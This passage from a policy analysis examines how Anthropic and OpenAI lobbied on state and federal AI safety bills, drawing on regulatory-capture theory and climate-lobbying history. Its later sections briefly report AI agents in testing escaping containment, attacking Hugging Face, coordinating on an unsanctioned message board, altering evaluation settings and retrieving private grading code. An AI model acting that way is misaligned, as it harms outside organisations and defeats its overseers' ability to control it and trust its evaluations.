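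On preemption, Amodei wrote that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. The words "primarily" and "most" allow exceptions, and Anthropic has wanted some before. In October, Cimino defended common federal standards for incident reports and the disclosure of test results, and warned that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any law that did not limit regulation elsewhere. A draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress would have overridden more state law than those standards. Amodei now says its preemption clause was too broad and that he had not read the text.

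These proposals are detailed, but they are still support in principle because none of them commits Anthropic to a named bill. Amodei says Anthropic will judge state and federal bills by how closely they match his principles, and will support them or propose amendments. Anthropic may have few allies. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Eva Terry, 2026) reported that his proposals were received coolly outside the company. OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh found no role for government in it and no means of enforcement.

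### Does a bill need a large company's neutrality?

SB 1047 is Amodei's main example, and it only partly supports him. The California legislature passed the bill despite opposition from most of the industry, and the governor then vetoed it. Amodei predicted that a bill without a neutral company would fail, but the word used for this in the Chinese translation of his post can mean either "vetoed" or "voted down." His prediction was correct if he meant a veto, but SB 1047 is a counterexample if he meant that such a bill cannot get through a legislature.

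The laws that states did enact are consistent with his rule. None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois faced united opposition from developers. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass all of them, and OpenAI has endorsed their shared framework as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. But the pattern would be the same if the companies' support made no difference and they accepted bills that were mild or bound to pass.

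That alternative is quite plausible in Illinois, where SB 315 might have become law even if Anthropic had opposed it. The bill passed by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026) reported. Both votes exceeded the three fifths needed to override a veto. TechNet, a technology trade association, had objected to the bill's audit requirement in committee without much effect.

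Outside AI, companies have sometimes lost even when they were united. In 2018 California enacted a net neutrality law over the opposition of the large broadband providers, whose trade associations then sued to overturn it. So the rule is probably too strong as a general claim about legislation, but it is more convincing as advice about a governor who is undecided and worried about harming a local industry. Signing a bill looks risky to such a governor when all the companies warn of disaster, and less risky when one of them stays neutral.

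Passing a bill in Congress is harder. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but a federal AI bill will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The climate bill failed in the Senate even though USCAP represented far more corporate support than one company's neutrality. Winning over companies therefore does not guarantee winning over legislators, even if a bill has little chance without the companies' support.

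Anthropic has grown, and Amodei now describes it as a large AI company, the first to support real power to block a release. If so, Anthropic's support should be enough to meet his condition, and legislators have less reason to weaken a bill for the sake of OpenAI, Google or Meta. If a second company still has to be neutral, as with SB 53, new laws can go only as far as the least hostile of those three will tolerate, which may be well short of Amodei's five principles.

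### Did SB 53 lead to stronger laws?

Amodei says SB 53 enabled Anthropic to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also credits the company with a key part in passing Illinois's SB 315, which he considers the strongest such law in the country. Illinois is good evidence for his argument. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws, then adds mandatory independent audits and stronger whistleblower protections. The Springfield Business Journal reported that Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing on 6 July 2026.

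SB 315 also shows how one law can build on another. Each large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, much as in California. An outside auditor then checks every year whether the developer is following its plan, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. Without a published plan, the auditor would have nothing definite to check. But developers write the plans themselves, so a company with a vague plan may pass its audit easily.

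A stronger bill is much easier to introduce than to pass. Davis Wright Tremaine counted Illinois as only the third state with a comprehensive law on frontier AI safety, so none of the other five states had enacted one by July 2026.

A first law can also become an argument against going further. While Illinois was debating SB 315, one critic complained that the state was breaking an understanding that three states would follow the same framework in the first year, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Illinois legislators ignored the complaint, but New York may have moved towards California's weaker standard. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's SB 53 became law. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted that New York initially passed something similar to Illinois's audit requirement.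 New York later amended its law, and Davis Wright Tremaine lists compulsory audits among the features that distinguish Illinois from both earlier states. If New York gave up audits to match California, SB 53 helped to weaken New York's law, although it later helped to strengthen Illinois's.

### Did overreach unite the opposition?

Amodei also blames safety advocates for some of the resistance that followed. He thinks that by pushing too strong a bill in 2024 and making it a partisan cause on social media, they unintentionally strengthened an anti-regulation alliance that shaped AI politics in 2025 and 2026. He says Anthropic spent much of those two years resisting federal preemption and funding opposition to Leading the Future, the industry's network of political committees.

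The people who organised against SB 1047 probably stayed organised afterwards, but the timing suggests that milder bills would not have satisfied them. When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, the main state bills on frontier AI were SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both much milder than SB 1047. The moratorium that Congress had debated that year would have stopped mild and strict state laws alike. An alliance that opposes nearly all regulation has little reason to soften its opposition when advocates ask for less. Climate campaigners had a similar experience in 2009, when the Tea Party opposed the House bill despite its generous concessions to industry.

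## The case that developers endorse regulation to protect themselves

Many critics suspect commercial interest even when a developer agrees with safety advocates, because companies can gain from regulation.

Developers could gain from regulation in three ways, which critics often fail to distinguish. A rule can shut out smaller rivals. It can require only what the leading companies already do, which costs them little and forces competitors to catch up. Or a mild law can make legislators less inclined to pass a strict one. Which of these applies matters to a safety group choosing its partners, because it affects how long a developer's support is likely to last.

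### Stigler's theory and Yandle's bootleggers

This suspicion has a long history in economics. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit instead of having it forced on them. The article became the classic account of regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used that phrase in it.

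Stigler argued that industries ask governments for restrictions rather than money because a subsidy attracts new companies that claim a share of it, whereas a limit on entry keeps the gains among existing companies. When Stigler wrote, for example, the federal board that licensed airlines had not allowed any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938. Industries also use the law to hinder substitutes for their products. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

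Voters would presumably reject rules that protect companies if only the companies asked for them. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules pass anyway. Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support the same laws because bars compete with them. The Baptists make the moral case in public, while the bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics.

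Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that companies care more about a rule's details than its purpose. Bootleggers would never back a ban on Sunday drinking, only on Sunday sales. His example was a 1977 law that required every new coal plant to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated the law. Producers of dirty coal did too, because it removed their cleaner competitors' advantage.

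A company's support for a law doesn't make the law bad. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's article. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that harms the public and results from industry influence. Lobbying that leads to a useful law isn't capture under this definition, though lobbying that prevents a law may be.

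The three motives predict different behaviour:

| Motive | What the company should support | What would count against the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Shut out smaller rivals | Licences or high fixed costs for every developer | Support for exempting small developers |
| Lock in existing practice | Duties that match what it already does | Support for duties that would change its own conduct |
| Head off a stricter law | A mild law that limits later ones, once a stricter law looks likely | Support for strict rules when nothing worse is in prospect |

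### Shutting out smaller rivals

Stigler's reasoning explains why USCAP's electric utilities wanted free allowances, which were a subsidy that new companies could not share because they have no past emissions. But the allowances were a weak barrier to entry. An established company that uses a free allowance gives up the chance to sell it, so old and new companies face the same cost for each extra ton of emissions.

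Some members stood to gain more from rules that raised their competitors' costs. One was Exelon, the country's largest nuclear power company. A carbon price raises costs at coal and gas plants, which tends to push up the price of electricity. Nuclear plants receive the higher price without needing allowances. According to HuffPost's *Internal Memo* (2009), Exelon's chief executive, John Rowe, told investors that the House bill would add $700 million to $750 million to annual revenue for every $10 on the price of an allowance. At the expected price of $15 to $18, that is $1.05 billion to $1.35 billion a year. On the day the bill was introduced, Exelon (2009) publicly urged a House committee to approve it. General Electric and DuPont also stood to gain through wind power, whereas Duke Energy and the oil companies had more to lose.

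EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* summarises research in which the economist Ashwin Rode and a co-author forecast how the House bill would affect the value of listed companies, then compared the forecasts with lobbying records. Companies that expected to gain spent more on lobbying than those that expected to lose, but the losers' spending was more effective. The researchers calculated that lobbying had cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 percent. A safety group may therefore be outmatched even when its partners would profit from a bill.

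Opponents of regulation often accuse AI developers of wanting to shut out rivals. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* (2025) responded to a newspaper essay in which Amodei opposed the moratorium on state AI laws and called for a federal transparency standard. The magazine argued that his proposals would reduce competition for Anthropic, and for that reason favored less regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who know little about AI seek advice from dominant companies with an interest in the outcome.

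Suppose a law costs every developer $5 million a year in tests and paperwork. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that makes $5 billion a year, and half of revenue for one that makes $10 million. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the smaller company pays nothing.

Frazier (2026) explains in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* that Amodei relies on such exemptions in his reply. Amodei points to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Frazier notes that start-ups say they face extra costs despite the exemptions. They could be right if large customers demand the same documents from every supplier, or if investors expect a start-up to outgrow its exemption. Even so, a law that binds only the largest developers is a weak barrier to entry. OpenAI's 2023 proposal to license powerful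 models was closer to Stigler's airline board, although its effect would have depended on which models needed a licence.

An exemption for small developers is weak evidence of large developers' good motives, however. Stigler observed that small companies have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8 percent. A large developer might accept an exemption simply because the bill could not pass without it.

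Some opponents of central regulation also doubt that developers are seeking a barrier to entry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for one in recent decades. It describes a greater risk that an AI regulator would face pressure from groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, such as lawyers, universities and the healthcare industry.

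### Writing existing practice into law

USCAP's critics had a version of this complaint, because the Blueprint's generous offsets might have let companies carry on much as before.

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large AI companies may want to turn their current practices into law. That would spare them new compliance spending and make their competitors meet the same standard. SB 53 fits this description quite well, because Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for managing dangerous capabilities, in 2023, two years before California required large developers to publish safety plans. A think-tank executive in the same study worried that such voluntary policies were setting the agenda for regulation.

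A law that matches existing practice can still protect the public, because it stops companies from abandoning the practice when competition gets harder and binds developers that never adopted it. Amodei's "race to the top" closely resembles the strategy the staffer described. That strategy does harm if the practice is inadequate and the law makes it look sufficient. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) calls one form of this "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety without doing anything meaningful.

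Anthropic's latest proposals are harder to explain as self-protection. It has proposed a compulsory waiting period more than four times as long as its voluntary one, so the law would change Anthropic's own conduct. But Anthropic hasn't yet had to back such a wait in a specific bill, so it has given up little by proposing one.

### Heading off a stricter law

Several USCAP companies had this motive because they feared EPA regulation. According to HuffPost, Exelon's head of government affairs thought some Republican senators were making a similar calculation. She believed they saw regulation as inevitable and the weak economy as a chance to make the bill more moderate.

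Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, complained that the debate over the bill's failure had sometimes obscured what companies preferred. A company that backs a moderate bill for fear of a harsh one may want no law at all, and no one can tell from its public statements whether it does. Such a company is the least reliable kind of partner for a safety group, because its support depends on the threat of a harsher law, which neither of them controls.

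Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an advocate of light AI regulation quoted in Reason, said the real debate was between a federal law that required only transparency and state laws with audits, liability and even criminal penalties. Anyone who sees the choice this way has a reason to support a transparency law even if they don't believe AI is especially dangerous.

Anthropic's record is mixed evidence that developers endorse regulation to protect themselves. Amodei argued in a national newspaper against a moratorium on state regulation, which a company that wanted to avoid strict laws should have welcomed. But Anthropic's 2026 draft bill would have overridden a good deal of state law, as one would expect from such a company.

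Consumer advocates draw the opposite conclusion from Reason's. Birhane and colleagues describe a coalition of consumer, labour and other groups that launched a "People's AI Action Plan" because they believed Big Tech interests had written the White House's plan. People who agree that developers are acting selfishly can still disagree about the remedy. Those who think companies use strict rules to exclude rivals have reason to want fewer rules, while those who think companies use weak rules to avoid strict ones have reason to want stronger rules and officials who depend less on the industry's expertise.

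Accusing others of regulatory capture can also serve a company's interests. Wei and colleagues question whether some corporate accusers are sincere, including Andreessen Horowitz, which later backed Leading the Future.

### What studies of AI lobbying have found

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American policy experts from government, research and civil society. They excluded anyone then working for a general-purpose AI developer. Most interviewees worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that developers were building barriers to entry. One said such barriers made no sense when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The other said developers had not yet made their products commercially successful, a reason that no longer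 holds.

The interviewees described several channels of influence. Agenda-setting, such as shaping officials' views of which risks matter, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and companies' control of information about their own systems in nine. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Their answers are now mainly of historical interest because they predate all the state laws on frontier AI and record outsiders' impressions.

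Birhane and colleagues looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles, 25 that researchers had collected themselves and 75 Reuters reports from periods between October 2023 and March 2025. They found 249 instances of 27 "mechanisms", from lobbying to disregard for existing laws. The most common justification, present in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. This fits the fear that companies will weaken rules better than the fear that they will use rules to keep out competitors. But identifying a mechanism requires judgement, and the two people who labelled each article chose identical mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 before discussing their disagreements. Birhane and colleagues also did not try to measure how far capture has gone.

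Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested whether companies overwhelm federal officials with technical evidence. They analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 government requests for views on AI. For comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. The researchers concluded that public comments alone offered little evidence of this form of regulatory capture, but noted that AI companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. Their business category included many kinds of company, so the result may not apply to frontier developers.

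### Telling self-interest from conviction

It would be more revealing to compare what a developer asked for with what the law then contained, but these studies do not. Yandle's point about details suggests looking at the amendments a company seeks in private, because they show which parts of a bill it cares about. Wei and colleagues noted that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private than in public.

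Companies' lobbying on climate policy tends to match their business models. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2026) found that American companies lobbying against climate rules had more carbon-intensive businesses, while those lobbying for them did more green innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products, so differences between their positions need another explanation. One possible explanation is conviction. Another is the value of a reputation for safety, which helps Anthropic recruit staff and may help it win customers.

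Even a long record of supporting regulation can leave a company's motives unclear. Atomic Insights' *USA Today profile of Exelon CEO John Rowe* used Yandle's theory to explain Rowe's climate lobbying and judged that he was "most definitely in this for the money". But Glace, testifying to the Senate for Exelon, said that Rowe had first argued for a carbon tax in 1992, before the merger that created the company. Exelon also wanted local utilities to receive free allowances, though this would not have benefited Exelon directly. Its spokeswoman explained that a sudden rise in prices might turn people against the law and lead to its repeal. After the campaign failed, Rowe said that the country needed no new laws to shift to cleaner energy, according to Atomic Insights' *Exelon CEO Thinks Electricity is Cheap and Clean Enough Already*. He may have changed his mind about what was necessary, or the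 law may have become less valuable to Exelon.

An AI developer could provide clearer evidence by endorsing a bill that would cost it more than it would cost its competitors, when no stricter bill was likely to pass. None of the three motives would easily explain such an endorsement. If OpenAI proposed licensing in 2023 to keep out rivals, we would expect it to have kept lobbying for licences once legislators began writing bills.

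## Whether OpenAI's support for regulation has lasted when specific bills came up

OpenAI proposed licences, but less than two years later it asked for a voluntary federal framework instead. In 2026 it changed direction again and endorsed several binding state laws.

### The licensing proposal of May 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that the government consider a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above some level of sophistication (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also wanted companies to test models before release, bring in outside testers and publish the results. His wording left open whether developers would need licenses or only have to register their models. Registration is much weaker, since a developer only has to inform the government about a model.

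Altman was firmer when Senator John Kennedy asked which rules he would write. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. The agency would set safety standards, and independent experts would check whether developers met them. Cheddar reported that the agency would block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", or copy themselves and escape their developer's control.

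Few companies would have needed a licence. GeekWire reported that Altman wanted oversight to focus on the small number that could train the largest models, including OpenAI and Microsoft. He also told the senators that licensing was meant for much more powerful future systems and that the models of the time did not require it. OpenAI could therefore support licensing without expecting to need a licence for the products it was selling.

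Several senators liked the idea of a national AI regulator. Akin's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023) reports that Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham discussed its merits, and that Durbin could not recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them. Others doubted that an agency would work. Josh Hawley thought agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee, and preferred to let people sue AI companies. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that developers would outmaneuver a regulator that lacked money and scientific expertise.

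The other two witnesses disagreed about whether to create a new agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed one and wanted existing regulators to regulate particular uses of AI. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and frequent critic of OpenAI, wanted a safety review before any model reached the mass market, like the approval process for drugs, and an agency that could recall models afterwards. Altman's position was closer to Marcus's than to IBM's. But Congress never created the agency, so OpenAI never had to decide whether to accept one with real staff and deadlines.

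### Opposition to binding rules, 2023 to 2025

When Altman testified, OpenAI was already resisting part of the European Union's AI Act, which was still being negotiated. The Act puts heavier duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the draft. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, the company had argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat such models as high-risk by default. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same outcome, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI contributed.

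Altman wanted licences for future models, while his company objected to a burden on existing ones. These positions were technically consistent, and in practice both left the products OpenAI was then selling lightly regulated.

California's SB 1047 was a harder test of OpenAI's support because it dealt with the catastrophic risks Altman had described to the Senate. On 21 August 2024, the day Anthropic sent Newsom its hesitant support, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it. Kwon argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate risks to national security. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions. The bill was milder than OpenAI's own proposal in one respect, because it would not have required a licence.

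Kwon's main argument, which was about whether a state should act at all, probably had little influence on Newsom's veto that September. The Office of the Governor of California (2024) announced that the bill fell short of a "flexible, comprehensive solution" and that Newsom had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days. His objection was to how SB 1047 worked. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he said it set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting.

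OpenAI objected to state laws, but it also stopped asking Washington for strict ones. In March 2025 it proposed that the federal government preempt state AI laws and offer developers a voluntary framework, which Fortune (2025) reported "would not set rules". Two months later Altman returned to the Senate and warned against letting ill-considered regulation slow American companies down, according to Fortune (2025). At the same hearing, The Washington Post reported, he called it "disastrous" to require government approval before the release of powerful AI, although he had proposed almost exactly that in 2023.

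In a summary of its latest letter to Newsom, published in August 2025, OpenAI said it had "consistently argued" for consistent federal guidelines (OpenAI, 2025). It had consistently wanted the federal government to set the rules, but it had moved from supporting licences to supporting voluntary agreements, which are less strict.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, sent the letter on 11 August 2025, while California's next attempt at regulation, SB 53, was before the legislature. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked the state to treat a developer as complying with its requirements if the developer had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice for AI models, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

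OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code and had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models, so under Lehane's proposal it would have counted as complying with the California law the day the law took effect. The European code has some substance, since it helps companies show they are meeting the AI Act. But the word "or" mattered here too, because a voluntary agreement with a federal agency would have been enough on its own to replace the duties imposed by state law.

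Lehane also asked California to exempt small developers. That request and the retreat from licensing are evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted regulation to shut out smaller rivals.

Lehane now lists SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", but that word fits only the period after the bill became law. Before then, OpenAI had asked for a way to avoid the bill's duties. GRIP's *AI companies to reveal safety protocols after Governor Newsom signs SB 53* described the signing as the end of a lobbying battle between legislators and companies including OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic had endorsed the bill by then. Lehane's 2025 letter does not name SB 53, so OpenAI can say that the letter never formally opposed it.

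OpenAI's record on child safety was similar. In October 2025, the office of California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan accused the company of lobbying against a child-safety bill (California Assembly Democratic Caucus, *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation*, 2025). Ten months later, OpenAI publicly commended Bauer-Kahan for her work on a different child-safety bill.

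### From "reverse federalism" to mandatory national rules

OpenAI's support for Illinois's SB 315, including its compulsory audits, was the first sign of change. Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode, a regular critic of the company, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* attributed the support to the industry's failing campaign for a friendly federal law, which had led Lehane to a backup plan of getting a "critical mass" of states to pass laws the industry could accept.

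On 15 July 2026, Lehane set out a plan he called "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). States would copy one another's laws until they had in effect created a national standard, which Congress could then adopt. He named three elements of the standard: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that adding much more would lead to "policy creep", and said states should leave national security and highly technical reviews to federal experts. OpenAI was now backing binding duties, but it also wanted to limit how much later states could add to them.

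Later that month, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The evaluation group METR found in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The event was close to the example Altman had given the Senate in 2023 because the models got out of their developer's control, though they did not need to copy themselves to do harm.

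California's disclosure rules did not cover the incident, so the public learned of it only because OpenAI chose to reveal it. On 21 August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major developer to ask for changes to the law.

OpenAI wanted the law to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face but not incidents confined to the developer's own systems. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers in July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. No third party's data was involved, so a rule with OpenAI's definition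 would not have required the company to report the incident.

OpenAI also made the request only ten days before California's legislative session ended on 31 August. In September, Lehane was still describing prompt notice to affected organisations as something the company advocated.

*The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), published on 9 September, called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. The rules would cover testing, independent assessment, security and incident reports, and would apply only to the few companies at the frontier. Lehane also wrote that developers should have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) treated this as a reversal, and it was plainly a reversal from the voluntary framework of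 March 2025.

The proposal still gave the government less power than Altman's had in 2023. Lehane wanted shared standards for when AI development should slow or stop, but he did not propose a licence or explain who could enforce a stop. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists compulsory alignment tests before deployment among OpenAI's demands. However, Lehane's post describes the compulsory test as a step OpenAI had taken itself before deploying its Astra model more widely inside the company.

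At the federal level, OpenAI was still offering support in principle. Lehane wrote that the company expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but he did not name a bill. He had been slightly more specific in July, when he called the Obernolte–Trahan draft a productive step and thought many of its provisions deserved support.

### What became of the four California bills

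The September post was more concrete about California, where OpenAI endorsed four named bills. All of them became law within three weeks:

| Bill | Main requirement | Who has to comply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Standards for organisations that assess AI systems | Organisations that seek state recognition | Signed 9 September |
| AB 1405 | Registration and independence rules for AI auditors | Auditors | Signed 9 September |
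| SB 1119 | Age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls | Chatbot companies, including OpenAI | Signed 10 September |
| AB 1864 | Federal screening standards for synthetic DNA | Gene-synthesis companies and equipment makers | Enacted 30 September |

Of the bills OpenAI endorsed, only SB 1119 put substantial new duties on the company. SB 813 creates a voluntary system, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's press release *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 regulates the auditors, and Xinhua reported that the state has until 2029 to set up their register. AB 1864 fines gene-synthesis companies up to $5,000 a day, as CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) shows, but it does not apply to AI developers.

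The timing also made the endorsements less useful. The legislature had passed all four bills before Lehane's post appeared, so the post could influence only Governor Newsom. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that he signed SB 813 and AB 1405 that same Wednesday. An announcement made on the day of the signing is unlikely to have changed his mind.

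OpenAI did break with part of its industry. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, AI safety groups supported SB 813 and technology trade associations opposed it. One of those associations, the Business Software Alliance, objected that both audit bills would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI had made much the same argument to Newsom a year earlier. Lehane acknowledged that the company had previously declined to endorse some of the bills it now supported. An endorsement of SB 813 would have had more effect while legislators were still debating it.

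SB 1119 is the most informative case, since OpenAI backed it before the final vote and has to obey it. Politico reported that Altman had tried to reach Newsom in the last week of August to influence the bill. Legislators amended it on Friday 28 August, and one change narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue AI companies. OpenAI's letter of support, *Senate Bill 1119* (OpenAI, 2026), is dated the same day. The Assembly passed the bill the following Monday (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026).

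The sequence suggests that OpenAI traded its support for less liability, but the evidence is incomplete. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* reported that Altman's role in the changes was unclear, and a person familiar with the matter denied that he and Newsom had spoken directly that week. An Assembly committee had approved the bill 11 to 1 two weeks earlier, so it may well have passed without OpenAI's support. Even after the changes, the law limits how long minors can use chatbots, requires companies to alert parents to signs of self-harm, and can make companies liable if they fail to act (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

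### Why OpenAI changed its position

Lehane attributed OpenAI's change of position on the California bills to new evidence of danger. He cited a recent jump in capabilities and OpenAI research in which AI agents performed some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. The August request supports this explanation, because it addressed the exact gap that the Hugging Face attack had revealed, while a company that only wanted good publicity could have asked for something vaguer.

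But the attack cannot explain all of OpenAI's support for regulation. OpenAI had backed Illinois's audits and announced its state strategy before the models broke out, although Constantin reports that its agents had already been escaping their restrictions for months. A jump in research ability also has little to do with parental controls, so the company's support for SB 1119 needs another explanation.

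Public pressure may explain OpenAI's support. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety requirements* (2026) connects the September announcement with several incidents in which AI models had accessed outside systems during tests, and with Reuters' own report of unsanctioned communications on more than ten previously undisclosed websites. Families had also blamed chatbots for the deaths of teenagers. SB 1119 is named after Adam Raine, a Californian boy who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT, so opposing the bill in 2026 would have been very damaging for OpenAI.

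Legal pressure may also have mattered, though the largest case came too late to explain the change. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, the Los Angeles Times reported, two months after the company called for mandatory rules. But OpenAI could already have foreseen a lawsuit in August. Asking for a stricter law might help it argue that it had acted responsibly, but it also amounts to admitting that the existing safeguards were inadequate.

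The prospect of stricter laws best explains the July post. OpenAI had failed to get a voluntary federal framework, three states had passed binding laws, and others were considering their own. Lehane's warning about policy creep fits a company trying to settle on a tolerable standard before legislators wrote a harsher one. By September his tone had changed, and he wrote that making state laws consistent "does not mean freezing requirements in place". OpenAI had by then also asked for an addition to SB 53 that nobody was about to impose on it.

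OpenAI's position probably changed in two steps. It accepted binding rules in the first half of 2026 mainly because they were coming anyway, and went further after July because of the attack. It is harder to tell whether alarm or embarrassment drove the second step, since the attack would have caused both. OpenAI's later behaviour could help distinguish them, because a company that has concluded its models are dangerous should keep asking for stronger rules after press coverage fades, while one managing its reputation has less reason to.

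### Comparison with the companies that left USCAP

OpenAI fought or tried to soften specific rules from 2023 to 2025 and supported stronger ones later. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar moved in the opposite direction. They agreed to the Blueprint before Congress had a bill based on it, and left once the oil companies could see what the bills would cost them. A safety group that had relied on Altman's testimony would have lost OpenAI as a partner as soon as California wrote a bill, just as EDF and NRDC lost those companies. But a group that had given up on OpenAI in 2024 would not have expected its support for stronger rules in 2026.

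The same calculation could explain both patterns, since a company has less reason to compromise once it thinks it can avoid a law. The three companies left USCAP the month after Scott Brown's election made the Senate less favourable to climate legislation. OpenAI became more supportive of regulation as state laws passed and its hopes of avoiding them faded. If this is right, less pressure from legislators could weaken the company's support.

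OpenAI's position in 2026 is still firmer than the oil companies' ever was, because some of the bills it backed are now law. USCAP needed its members to stay until Congress voted, and those that left hurt a bill that was still pending. OpenAI would still be subject to SB 1119 and Illinois's audits if it withdrew its support. It could lobby to repeal or override them, but that would take new legislation and a public reversal.

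OpenAI has committed itself no further on federal legislation than ConocoPhillips did when it left USCAP while still professing a strong commitment to a federal solution. State bills are a better test of OpenAI's support for regulation. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI supported independent audits in a Massachusetts frontier safety bill. OpenAI took this position before the bill passed, and the audits would bind it directly. If Massachusetts legislators make the audits stricter than those in Illinois, OpenAI will have to choose between its support for audits and its warning about policy creep.

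## How state laws push companies to bargain, and what federal preemption would change

A company may accept a law it dislikes if it expects something worse without one. Several of USCAP's companies feared that the EPA would regulate them if Congress did not. AI developers worry instead about the growing number of differing state laws. Since June 2026 they have also worried about federal officials, who may restrict a model at short notice. The main federal proposals since 2025 would all have taken power from the states, so safety groups have to judge what they would get in exchange.

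### The EPA threat in the climate campaign

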